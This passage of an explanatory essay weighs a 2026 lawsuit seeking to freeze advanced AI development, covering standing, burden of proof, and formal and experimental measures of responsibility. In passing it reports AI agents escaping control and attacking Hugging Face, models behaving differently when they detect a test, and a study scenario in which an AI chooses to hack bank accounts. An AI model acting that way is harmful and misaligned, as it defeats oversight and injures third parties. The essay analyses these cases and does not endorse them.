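The groups also argue that the companies cannot control their models because they don't fully understand them. Hetzscholdt, who finds the evidence of safety problems persuasive, objects that incomplete understanding is not the same as lack of control. People manage the risks of aircraft and medicines without being able to predict them with certainty. Doctors, for example, used general anaesthetics safely for generations without knowing how they worked. But they were using the same few drugs on millions of patients,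 while each new AI model behaves somewhat differently from the last. To answer the objection, the groups need evidence of how often and how badly control fails, and the incidents of 2026 provide some.

### Can a diverted salary count as an injury?

Until 2004, anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the general public. Some lawyers used this to extract settlements from garages and restaurants over trivial breaches, though they had no client who had lost anything. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the practice it is suing over. The attorney general and certain local prosecutors can still sue without such a loss.

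This requirement is part of standing, which determines whether a plaintiff can bring a case at all. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat of harm from the companies' models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

The leading California decision on such claims is *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023). An association of doctors objected to an insurer's policy that allegedly penalised doctors for referring patients outside its network. The association's staff spent an estimated 200 to 250 hours responding, partly by advising doctors. The state's supreme court held that this could count as lost money or property because the association lost the use of that time for other work, even though it would have paid the same salaries anyway. An organisation qualifies if it had a genuine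 mission before the dispute, the practice threatened that mission, and it spent staff time or money responding. Time and money spent on the lawsuit or on preparing for it do not count.

Public Citizen had a general mission of protecting consumers decades before the dispute, so it may pass this test fairly easily. A group that exists to warn people about AI has a harder case, because that was already its planned work and it is less clear what it gave up. The lawsuit could probably continue even if only one of the four groups qualified.

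The loss must also result from the practices the groups want to stop. If the Heat Initiative's staff spent their time on chatbots that are already on sale, existing products caused that loss, but the order would mainly affect future products.

Federal courts are stricter. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by paying for research and advocacy against a policy it dislikes. California's courts do not have to follow that rule. At $60 an hour, 250 hours would cost a nonprofit $15,000, far less than the billions that the order could cost the companies. But the nonprofit's loss only determines whether it may ask for the order, and the court decides separately whether to grant it.

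The legal test rests on a moral claim that people who create a risk shouldn't push the cost of preventing it onto everyone else. A lab saves money when it skips a precaution, and hospitals, parents and nonprofits then spend money protecting themselves. If the companies culpably created the danger, these people should not have had to pay any of that cost. The groups want the companies to stop making this spending necessary. They are not asking for their money back, since the Unfair Competition Law gives private plaintiffs no damages.

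Outsiders can fairly complain about the cost of prevention only if the risk was unjustified and their response was sensible. A man who spends his savings on a bunker because he misread a news report cannot fairly ask OpenAI to repay him. Outsiders' spending shows that they took the danger seriously, but someone still has to show that the danger is real.

### Who has to prove what

In court, that burden falls on the nonprofits, as it does on most plaintiffs. Many campaigners think public policy should put it on the companies instead. An engineer must show that a bridge will carry its load before cars cross it, and a drug company must show that a medicine is safe before selling it. In their complaint, the nonprofits go further and claim that no other industry may regulate itself when its products are dangerous. That is an overstatement, because American companies can generally sell dietary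 supplements without first proving their safety to a regulator.

Opponents reply that the rules for bridges and drugs followed long experience of actual harm. The history of drug regulation supports them. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, and a year later Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe. Legislators knew what had gone wrong and what a test should look for.

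But this history shows how people came to adopt the rule, not that they had to wait for harm first. Once the rule existed, it covered new drugs that had never hurt anyone. Biologists also restricted their own work before any accident. In 1974 leading researchers called for a pause on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating a dangerous microbe. They met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on precautions, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued rules for the research it funded, which it relaxed as evidence of safety accumulated. AI has also already had incidents, though the harm from escaped agents has so far been small compared with what the groups fear.

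A stronger reason for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they have the models, the test results and the staff who can interpret them. A lab that had to prove safety would have a reason to test its models for danger, whereas it would do best by testing as little as possible if critics had to prove the danger.

Nobody knows what would prove an AI model safe. Engineers can calculate the load on a bridge and doctors can run a trial, but there is no accepted safety test for AI models, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. A demand for proof could therefore become a permanent ban. Phil Aroneanu of the Irreplaceable Education Fund says the freeze should last until the technology is under control and Americans "have a say and a stake in its future". Control is very hard to measure, and a company could not give Americans a say and a stake by improving its product.

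Stopping development would also deprive people of benefits, including people who have never heard of the lawsuit. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that AI will bring wider prosperity, health and freedom, as earlier technologies did. Drug regulation suggests that such losses can be large. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year fell by more than half after Congress tightened the rules in 1962, although others dispute how much of the fall the law caused. Patients who die waiting for a drug are as much victims as those killed by a bad one, but they are much harder to identify.

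The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit that some customers filed in September. It claims that the four developers illegally coordinated to slow AI development and may have harmed paying subscribers. The companies are also being sued for refusing to stop development. A court order or a statute would let them slow down together lawfully, which several of their leaders say they want.

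Who should bear the burden of proof depends partly on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a one-year freeze would cost $500 billion in lost benefits, while an uncontrolled system would do $50 trillion of damage. If the freeze were certain to prevent that damage, it would be worth its cost when the chance of damage exceeded 1 per cent. But the order would not bind developers in China or smaller American ones. If there were a 90 per cent chance that they would build an equally dangerous system anyway, the freeze would prevent only a tenth of the expected damage, and the chance of damage would have to exceed 10 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why the two sides can disagree about a freeze while agreeing about the danger. The example also suggests that critics should not have to prove that disaster is likely, but should have to show that the freeze would make it much less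 likely.

### Does a critic need a better plan?

Developers often ask critics what they would do instead. Sometimes they want a technical way to make AI safe, and sometimes a policy that would work among competing companies and countries.

Critics do not have to supply the technical solution. A resident who finds a crack in a dam can demand that the owner lower the water, even if the resident doesn't know how to mend concrete. The owner has the engineers and earns money from the dam, so finding a repair is his job. If he cannot find one, he has a reason to keep the water low. Likewise, if nobody knows how to control a more capable model, the lab cannot defend building it by pointing out that its critics don't know either.

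The request for a workable policy is more reasonable, because whether a risk is justified depends on the alternatives. An operation with a 20 per cent chance of killing the patient is reckless if she has a sore knee, but may be right if she will otherwise die within a month. Some developers say that if they stopped their own careful work, a less careful rival would take their place. A critic has to address that claim, though she doesn't have to propose a third option.

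An activist also has to justify more when she asks for more. If she only says a model is dangerous, she needs evidence that it is. The four nonprofits are asking for a specific court order, so they should be able to explain how a judge would measure capability, when the freeze would end, and why it would help if developers elsewhere carried on. It would be unfair to demand that they also solve alignment.

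Expert critics may owe more than other campaigners. Teller thought the physicists who opposed bombing Japan should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb, since nobody else could. Similarly, a former safety researcher who joins a campaign may have a duty to design the test a court would use to decide when to lift the freeze, if she can, while a parent who supports the same campaign does not.

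If critics have no duty to offer a solution, lacking a better idea is a poor reason for them to stay silent or for others to ignore them. But what they propose may still be unwise. A court could accept everything the nonprofits say about the danger and still refuse the freeze because a narrower order would do more good. Hetzscholdt takes roughly this position. He favours mandatory independent audits and stricter controls on agents but thinks the case for the injunction is considerably harder to make.

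### Connor Leahy and the duty of governments

The AI researcher Connor Leahy, who heads the company Conjecture, has argued that this question is for governments to answer. Pringle (2024) reported in *Asking Big Tech to police AI is like turning to ‘oil companies’* that Leahy told a London conference in April 2024 that companies "shouldn't even have to answer" society-wide questions about AI. He compared them to oil companies, which he said are not responsible for solving climate change. In his view, governments must stop oil companies from causing it or at least make them pay for the damage.

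Leahy must think companies owe something, because charging an oil company for a mess makes sense only if the mess is its responsibility. He probably meant that a company should not decide how much risk everyone else must accept. It is a party to the dispute, competition pushes it towards the riskier choice, and the people exposed to the risk cannot vote it out. A government can set the same limit for every company. On this reading, the state should set and enforce limits, but developers still have a duty not to impose unjustified risks, even where no law exists yet.

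Conn (2025), in *The Role of “Everyone Else” in the International Effort Toward Responsible AI*, agrees that preventing harm from AI will require government action, but says that governments cannot keep up and that responsibility must meanwhile fall on developers and users. She puts particular hope in technical organisations and in military standards, which she considers stricter than most commercial ones. She also concedes that research found one major computing association's professional code had no effect when people merely adopted it. Her argument is convincing for developers, who create and control the risk, but less so for ordinary users, who don't acquire a duty merely because everyone better placed to prevent harm has failed.

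American governments have acted, but unevenly. California has SB 53 and has sued OpenAI, while the federal government has mostly relied on a voluntary accord and tried to override state laws. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that none of the main federal attempts to override them had become a statute by late November. One bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding certain duties for AI developers, such as outside audits and incident reports, although one of its sponsors now wants stricter state laws to survive. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of both companies separately repeated their calls for tighter rules on November 30. So even if Leahy is right that the duty belongs to government, government may take years to carry it out.

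In the meantime, outsiders' main duty is to press the government to act, as Singer wanted people to do about famine. For most people this is a small duty, such as voting with the danger in mind and writing to a legislator, and it fits within Murphy's cap. An organisation that has promised to watch powerful companies has a greater duty because it has accepted that role.

Even such an organisation has no duty to sue. Lawsuits are expensive, and losing one can hurt people outside the case. If a California appeal court ruled that developing superintelligence was neither unlawful nor unfair, later plaintiffs with better evidence would find it harder to win. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are sceptical about suing to prevent an AI catastrophe. The groups may still have good reasons to try, but a nonprofit that spent the same money on getting a bill passed would also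 be doing its duty.

### Speaking for people who never chose you

Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's co-president, said that "We the People" should not tolerate the executives' risk-taking, and Aroneanu spoke of what most Americans feel, according to Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. Neither man was elected to represent the public. The four groups also have somewhat different aims, since the Heat Initiative is mainly concerned with children, while Aroneanu also mentions jobs and energy bills. Someone who fears rogue AI but likes cheap chatbots might share only some of these concerns.

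The groups have only asked a judge to decide, which anyone with standing may do. The objection that nobody elected them would be decisive if they were claiming the public's authority to stop AI development. In a lawsuit, the companies can answer, both sides can appeal, and the legislature can change the law if it dislikes the result. Padlocking an office door offers none of these protections. Zuckerberg, Altman and Amodei have no public mandate for their decisions either, so their companies can't object to unelected advocates without facing the same objection.

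Advocates can also be useful because they are not elected. Children and people in other countries cannot vote in California, so their interests will be considered only if somebody else raises them. This gives advocates a reason to speak, but they may describe those interests incorrectly. They should say who funds them, correct their mistakes and avoid presenting their own view as everybody's. The voters who passed Proposition 64 apparently had a similar worry, since they stopped people who had lost nothing themselves from suing on behalf of the general public.

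The judge's authority is a more serious problem. A single trial court would be deciding how fast a technology may advance, with effects far beyond California, and the patients or subscribers who would be harmed by a freeze are not parties to the case. The companies have every reason to describe those harms, but they are hardly neutral. California courts can also decline to issue an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law when it would draw them into complex policy that legislators or regulators are better equipped to handle. This seems a good reason to prefer a narrow order with an end date over an indefinite freeze. For example, a court could impose a one-year ban on AI systems running research without human supervision, which would give Congress and the state legislature time to decide on something more permanent.

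## Whether shares of responsibility can be calculated

When several parties are at fault for the same harm, a jury often has to assign each a percentage of the responsibility. Some computer scientists and philosophers have tried to calculate these shares with formulas. A small hypothetical case shows how well the formulas work.

Suppose a lab's board has five directors, and it takes three votes to release a model. A critic outside the lab knows of a dangerous flaw in the model. If she described it publicly, one director, Anna, would vote no instead of yes, and the other four would not change their votes. The critic keeps quiet, Anna votes yes and the board releases the model.

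### Counting the votes that would have to change

A natural way to test whether Anna's vote caused the release is to ask whether the board would have released the model without it. If the vote was 3 to 2, the board would not have, so her vote was a cause. If the vote was 5 to 0, the board would have released the model without her vote or any other single director's, so the test implies that nobody on the board caused the release.

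Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this result by asking whether the release would have depended on Anna's vote if some of the others had voted differently. Let k be the smallest number of other votes that would have to change for the release to depend on hers. Her degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). Someone whose conduct was not a cause of the outcome has a degree of 0.

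After a 3 to 2 vote, nothing else has to change for Anna's vote to matter, so k is 0 and her degree is 1. The other two directors who voted yes also have a degree of 1, and the two who voted no have a degree of 0. After a 5 to 0 vote, two other directors would have to switch before Anna's vote mattered, so k is 2 and each of the five directors has a degree of 1/3.

The critic's silence affected the release only through Anna's vote. If the vote was 3 to 2, speaking up would have made it 2 to 3 and stopped the release, so the critic's degree of responsibility is 1. If it was 5 to 0, speaking up would only have made it 4 to 1. Two more directors would have had to vote no to stop the release, so the critic's degree is 1/3.

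| Vote | k | Each director who voted yes | Silent critic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2 |
| 4 to 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The totals exceed 1 because each degree measures one person's relation to the outcome. Fair shares of a cost, by contrast, must add up to the whole. Counting the critic as responsible does not reduce the directors' responsibility, so Anna cannot say that her part is smaller because the critic also failed. In *Responsibility and the ‘Pie Fallacy’* (2021), the philosopher Alex Kaiserman uses the term "pie fallacy" for the assumption that there is a fixed amount of responsibility to divide.

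Someone's degree of responsibility can still fall because of what other people do. If the two directors who opposed the release change their minds, Anna's degree falls from 1 to 1/3, although she has done nothing differently. A director who wanted a low degree would therefore try to make the vote unanimous. This is hard to accept as an account of moral responsibility, and it gives some support to the excuse that somebody else would have done it anyway, which Dennis Thompson rejected. Chockler and Halpern point out that American tort law does not generally reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility because another also caused the injury.

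They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, and it does fit better, because the figure measures how close a person came to being decisive. A chief executive who releases a model alone has a degree of 1, and so does each of three directors who outvote two others.

The formula is also partly a matter of choice. Halpern's later paper *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calls it "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions an alternative that halves the degree of responsibility with each further change needed. After a unanimous vote, each director would then have a degree of 1/4 instead of 1/3, and no fact about the board shows which is correct.

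The critic's 1/3 after a unanimous vote is more doubtful than Anna's. The philosopher Philip Swenson (2019) describes John, who is too lazy to try to save a drowning child. Unknown to him, sharks would have killed him before he reached her. John seems not to be responsible for the child's death, though he may deserve criticism for not trying. Yet Chockler and Halpern's formula gives him a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because a single change, removing the sharks, would make the death depend on him.

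After a 5 to 0 vote, the critic is in much the same position as John, since speaking would not have stopped the release. Anna's vote would not have stopped it either, but she took part in the decision. Excusing her because her vote could not have stopped the release would raise the problem of many hands in a very small group.

### What the critic believed

The critic did the same thing whether the vote was 3 to 2 or 5 to 0, but her degree of responsibility is three times as high in the closer vote. In *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, Bernstein calls this kind of luck "proportionality luck" and argues that leading theories of causation cannot capture the causal differences that matter when we judge people's contributions.

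Chockler and Halpern have a second measure that removes some of the luck. A person's degree of blame is her expected degree of responsibility, given what she believed before she acted. Suppose the critic thought a 3 to 2 vote was 30 per cent likely and a 5 to 0 vote 70 per cent likely, and was sure that Anna would listen to her. Her degree of blame is:

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1/3 ≈ 0.53

It stays at 0.53 however the board votes. It would fall to about 0.21 if she thought there was only a 40 per cent chance that Anna would listen, whatever the other directors did.

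However, people can be careless in forming their beliefs. Chockler and Halpern imagine a doctor whose patient dies after he prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. His degree of blame for the death is 0 when it is calculated from what he believed. A lawyer could argue that he should have known about the danger and checked the patient's blood pressure, and his degree of blame is high if it is calculated from what he would then have believed.

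The critic might similarly have ignored a news report that the board was split. If a careful reader would have put the chance of a 3 to 2 vote at 90 per cent, her degree of blame by that standard is about 0.93. The formula works with either her own beliefs or the careful reader's, so someone still has to decide which to use. The same question arises about OpenAI's leaders before the attack on Hugging Face.

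### Beckers's definition for AI systems

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023), the philosopher Sander Beckers seeks a definition of responsibility that people can apply to an AI system's decisions and that the system can use in making them. He starts from three conditions. The agent must have had control over the action, the action must have caused the outcome, and the agent must have believed that it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. For an AI system, he treats the control condition as met whenever the program runs correctly. He mainly changes the other two conditions.

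Earlier definitions interpret the condition about beliefs in different ways. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, measure how much the agent believed her action raised the probability of the outcome. The critic thought that release was certain if she kept quiet and 70 per cent likely if she spoke, so her silence raised the probability by 0.3. But suppose all five directors vote yes, each certain that the other four will too. None thinks that her own vote affects the probability, so all five score 0. Beckers finds it unacceptable that nobody is responsible in such cases.

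Braham and van Hees instead ask whether the agent failed to minimise the probability of causing the outcome. All five directors fail this test, since each could have voted no and had no part in the release. However, the test gives the wrong answer when avoiding a causal role makes the harm more likely. In Beckers's example, a bomb is certain to explode if a man turns on a switch. If he leaves it off, there is a 60 per cent chance that someone else's switch will set off the bomb. Because of the wiring, his chance of being a cause of the explosion is 40 per cent if he turns the switch on and 60 per cent if he leaves it off, so an AI system that tried only to avoid causing harm would turn it on.

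Beckers therefore combines the two tests and gives priority to the probability of the outcome. An agent meets his condition about beliefs if it could have made the outcome less likely, or if it could have made its own causal role less likely without making the outcome more likely. The critic is responsible because speaking would have made the release less likely. A director who is certain of a unanimous vote is responsible because she could have declined to take part. This could matter for large groups of AI agents. If one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had refused to join in, the rest might well have succeeded anyway.

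Beckers also changes the definition of a cause. Braham and van Hees, like Porter and colleagues, count something as a cause if it is a necessary element in a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Once this test covers chains of events, it can give strange results. Suppose one gunman holds his fire, and a second gunman's bullet hits the victim as a result. Holding fire then counts as a cause of the death, although the first gunman's bullet would have killed the victim too. Beckers adds that the agent must have had an alternative that would not have led to the outcome by the same route or by part of it, so holding fire no longer counts as a cause. The critic's silence still counts as a cause of the release after either vote.

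Beckers then uses his definition to calculate a degree of responsibility. He takes the amount by which the action raised the probability of the outcome and adds the amount by which it raised the probability of causing it, multiplied by a weight, α. The critic's silence raised the probability of the release by 0.3. It was also certain to be a cause of the release, and speaking could not have been one, so her degree is 0.3 + α. A director who was certain of a unanimous vote has a degree of α. If α is 0.2, the critic scores 0.5 and the director 0.2. Beckers does not fix α, but the critic scores higher whatever its value, even though the director voted for the release and the critic only failed to object.

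Beckers treats responsibility as a weaker notion that comes before blame, and he does not claim that his definition measures blame. He also sets aside duties that come with a role, such as a captain's responsibility for a ship. Porter and colleagues would probably deny that AI systems have even this weaker kind of responsibility, since they hold that such systems cannot choose to act otherwise. Engineers could still use the definition to specify which outcomes a system should avoid causing.

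### Duty, sacrifice, gain and the source of the risk

None of these formulas shows whether the critic had a duty to speak. Halpern describes a hospital with 100 doctors, one of whom was assigned to a patient and forgot to treat him. Any of the other 99 could have treated him. If the calculation includes them, the patient's illness depends on each doctor's failure to treat him, so all 100 have a degree of responsibility of 1.

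Halpern avoids this by adding assumptions about what normally happens. Doctors do not normally treat patients assigned to someone else, so the other 99 no longer count as causes. But what counts as normal depends partly on moral rules. If outsiders normally say nothing about a lab's models, the critic's silence is not a cause and her degree of responsibility is 0. If she runs a watchdog that promised to report such flaws, her silence is abnormal, and her degree after a 3 to 2 vote is 1. Whoever calculates her degree therefore has to decide first what she had a duty to do.

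Chockler and Halpern's measures also leave out what she would have lost by speaking. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow for sacrifice. In their example, Bob could save Tom only by giving up his own life, and few people would blame him for not doing so. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner multiply the increase in probability by (N − c)/N, where c is the extra sacrifice the better action requires and N is a number larger than any sacrifice in the case. The larger N is, the less the sacrifice affects the result.

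Suppose N is 10. If the burden of speaking is 2, because the critic would spend a few unpleasant weeks answering the lab's lawyers, her score falls from 0.3 to 0.24. If the burden is 9, because she would lose her job and her home, her score falls to 0.03. But with N at 100, the same burden of 9 would reduce her score only to about 0.27. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the size of the reduction is somewhat subjective.

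The formulas don't factor in who gains. Anna may own stock that rises in value when the lab releases the model, while the critic earns nothing. After a 3 to 2 vote, they both still have a degree of responsibility of 1.

The formulas also give no special weight to having created the risk. Suppose the model would not exist without one engineer. Her degree is 1 however the board votes, so after a unanimous vote it is three times as high as that of each director who decided to release the model. Creating the danger can also count for too little. The man who pushed the child into the pond did something far worse than the bystander who watched her drown, but both have a degree of 1, because she would have lived if either had acted differently.

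Chockler and Halpern say they deliberately left intentions and alternative actions out of their measures. They have no doubt that Truman was partly responsible and to blame, in their sense, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but they say that judging whether he acted wrongly also requires considering what else he could have done and what would have followed. Their measures are useful for the narrower purpose of showing which people could have changed a decision and how many others would also have had to act differently.

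### How people spread blame in experiments

Most people assign blame without a formula, and psychologists have begun to study how they do this when AI is involved. Their judgments depend partly on how much the AI decided for itself. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants a story in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts. In one study, about 160 people each read one of three versions and rated the blame of the user and the AI separately from 0 to 100.

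| Who chose what | Average blame for the user | Average blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Participants blamed the AI much more when it chose the method, but whether it also chose the goal made almost no difference. They still gave the user nearly 50 points when the AI chose both, although the user had asked for neither the money nor the hacking. In another study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles of the human and the AI, and participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause, even where both did the same thing.

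Carro and Lagnado also tested what happens when the story includes the system's developer. Participants judged the developer to be an important cause, although it was far removed from the hacking. Mentioning the developer lowered their ratings of the user as a cause, but not their ratings of the AI. This looks partly like the pie fallacy, since the user had done the same thing in both versions. It could also be reasonable if hearing about the developer made participants think the user had less control than they had assumed.

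Developers and users both attract a lot of blame. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) ran three studies, with 1,153 participants, about harmful decisions made by AI systems. In one study, whether a system gave a simple explanation for its decision or none did not change how much participants blamed the machine, its developers or its users. But when the explanation was openly discriminatory, for example because it relied on race or gender, participants blamed the developers and users more, though they did not blame the machine more.

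Across the three studies, blame for developers depended mainly on whether the decision seemed unfair, and blame for users depended more on how harmful it seemed. Neither had much effect on blame for the machine, which depended on whether participants thought it made sense to blame machines at all. Those who thought so blamed machines about as much as they blamed the people. Lima and colleagues also tried to test the effect of autonomy by changing how independent the system seemed, but the change did not work as intended, so their results neither confirm nor contradict Carro and Lagnado's on that point.

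A court cannot make an AI system pay, so it matters how people reassign the AI's share of the blame once they learn this. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each participant read two of four stories, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data. They divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the AI, its user and the company that deployed it. The researchers then told them that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

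At first, 36 per cent of participants gave the AI some of the fault. When they had to reassign that fault, some of it went to the victim or the user instead of the company. This happened in 27 to 73 per cent of the cases in which a participant had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it. The range is too wide to show how common the shift is, but even the lower figure could matter to victims.

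Suppose a victim loses $100,000. A juror assigns 50 per cent of the fault to the company, 20 to the user, 30 to the AI and none to the victim. She then removes the AI and divides its 30 per cent equally among the other three, which leaves the company with 60, the user with 30 and the victim with 10. Under comparative fault, the victim's compensation falls to $90,000. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, which some American states still follow, the victim gets nothing.

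In the last part of the experiment, the researchers explained rules of this kind to participants and showed them how their percentages would affect the payments. Few participants changed their percentages enough to move a party across a threshold that determined who had to pay. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable, so a victim could make any one of them pay the full compensation due. This would protect a victim if one defendant had no money, but her compensation would still be reduced by whatever percentage of responsibility the jury had assigned to her.

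### Why blame given is not blame deserved

These experiments measure how people react to short stories. Carro and Lagnado call their approach descriptive, not normative, meaning that they report how people judge without saying how they should. The results matter because jurors decide who pays and legislators listen to voters. But a majority can be wrong about who deserves blame, as it can about what caused an accident.

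The way researchers ask the question also affects the answer. Carro and Lagnado's participants rated each party separately, and in the version where the AI chose hacking, the average scores add up to more than 120. The mock jurors' percentages had to add up to 100, so when the AI no longer had a share, the other parties' percentages had to rise, even if a participant thought no worse of them than before.

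Lima and colleagues describe an earlier study of bail decisions in which participants blamed AI and human decision-makers to a similar degree but did not give the machines the same forward-looking responsibilities. If blame requires a failure to meet a duty, as Porter and colleagues hold, it is hard to see which duty the machines had failed to meet. The participants may have been expressing anger at the harm, or using "blame" to mean little more than "cause".

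The mock trial gives the clearest example of undeserved blame. Between the first and second questions, the participants learned only that the law does not treat an AI system as a person. If the victim had taken reasonable care when the AI was on the list, that was still true after the researchers removed the AI.
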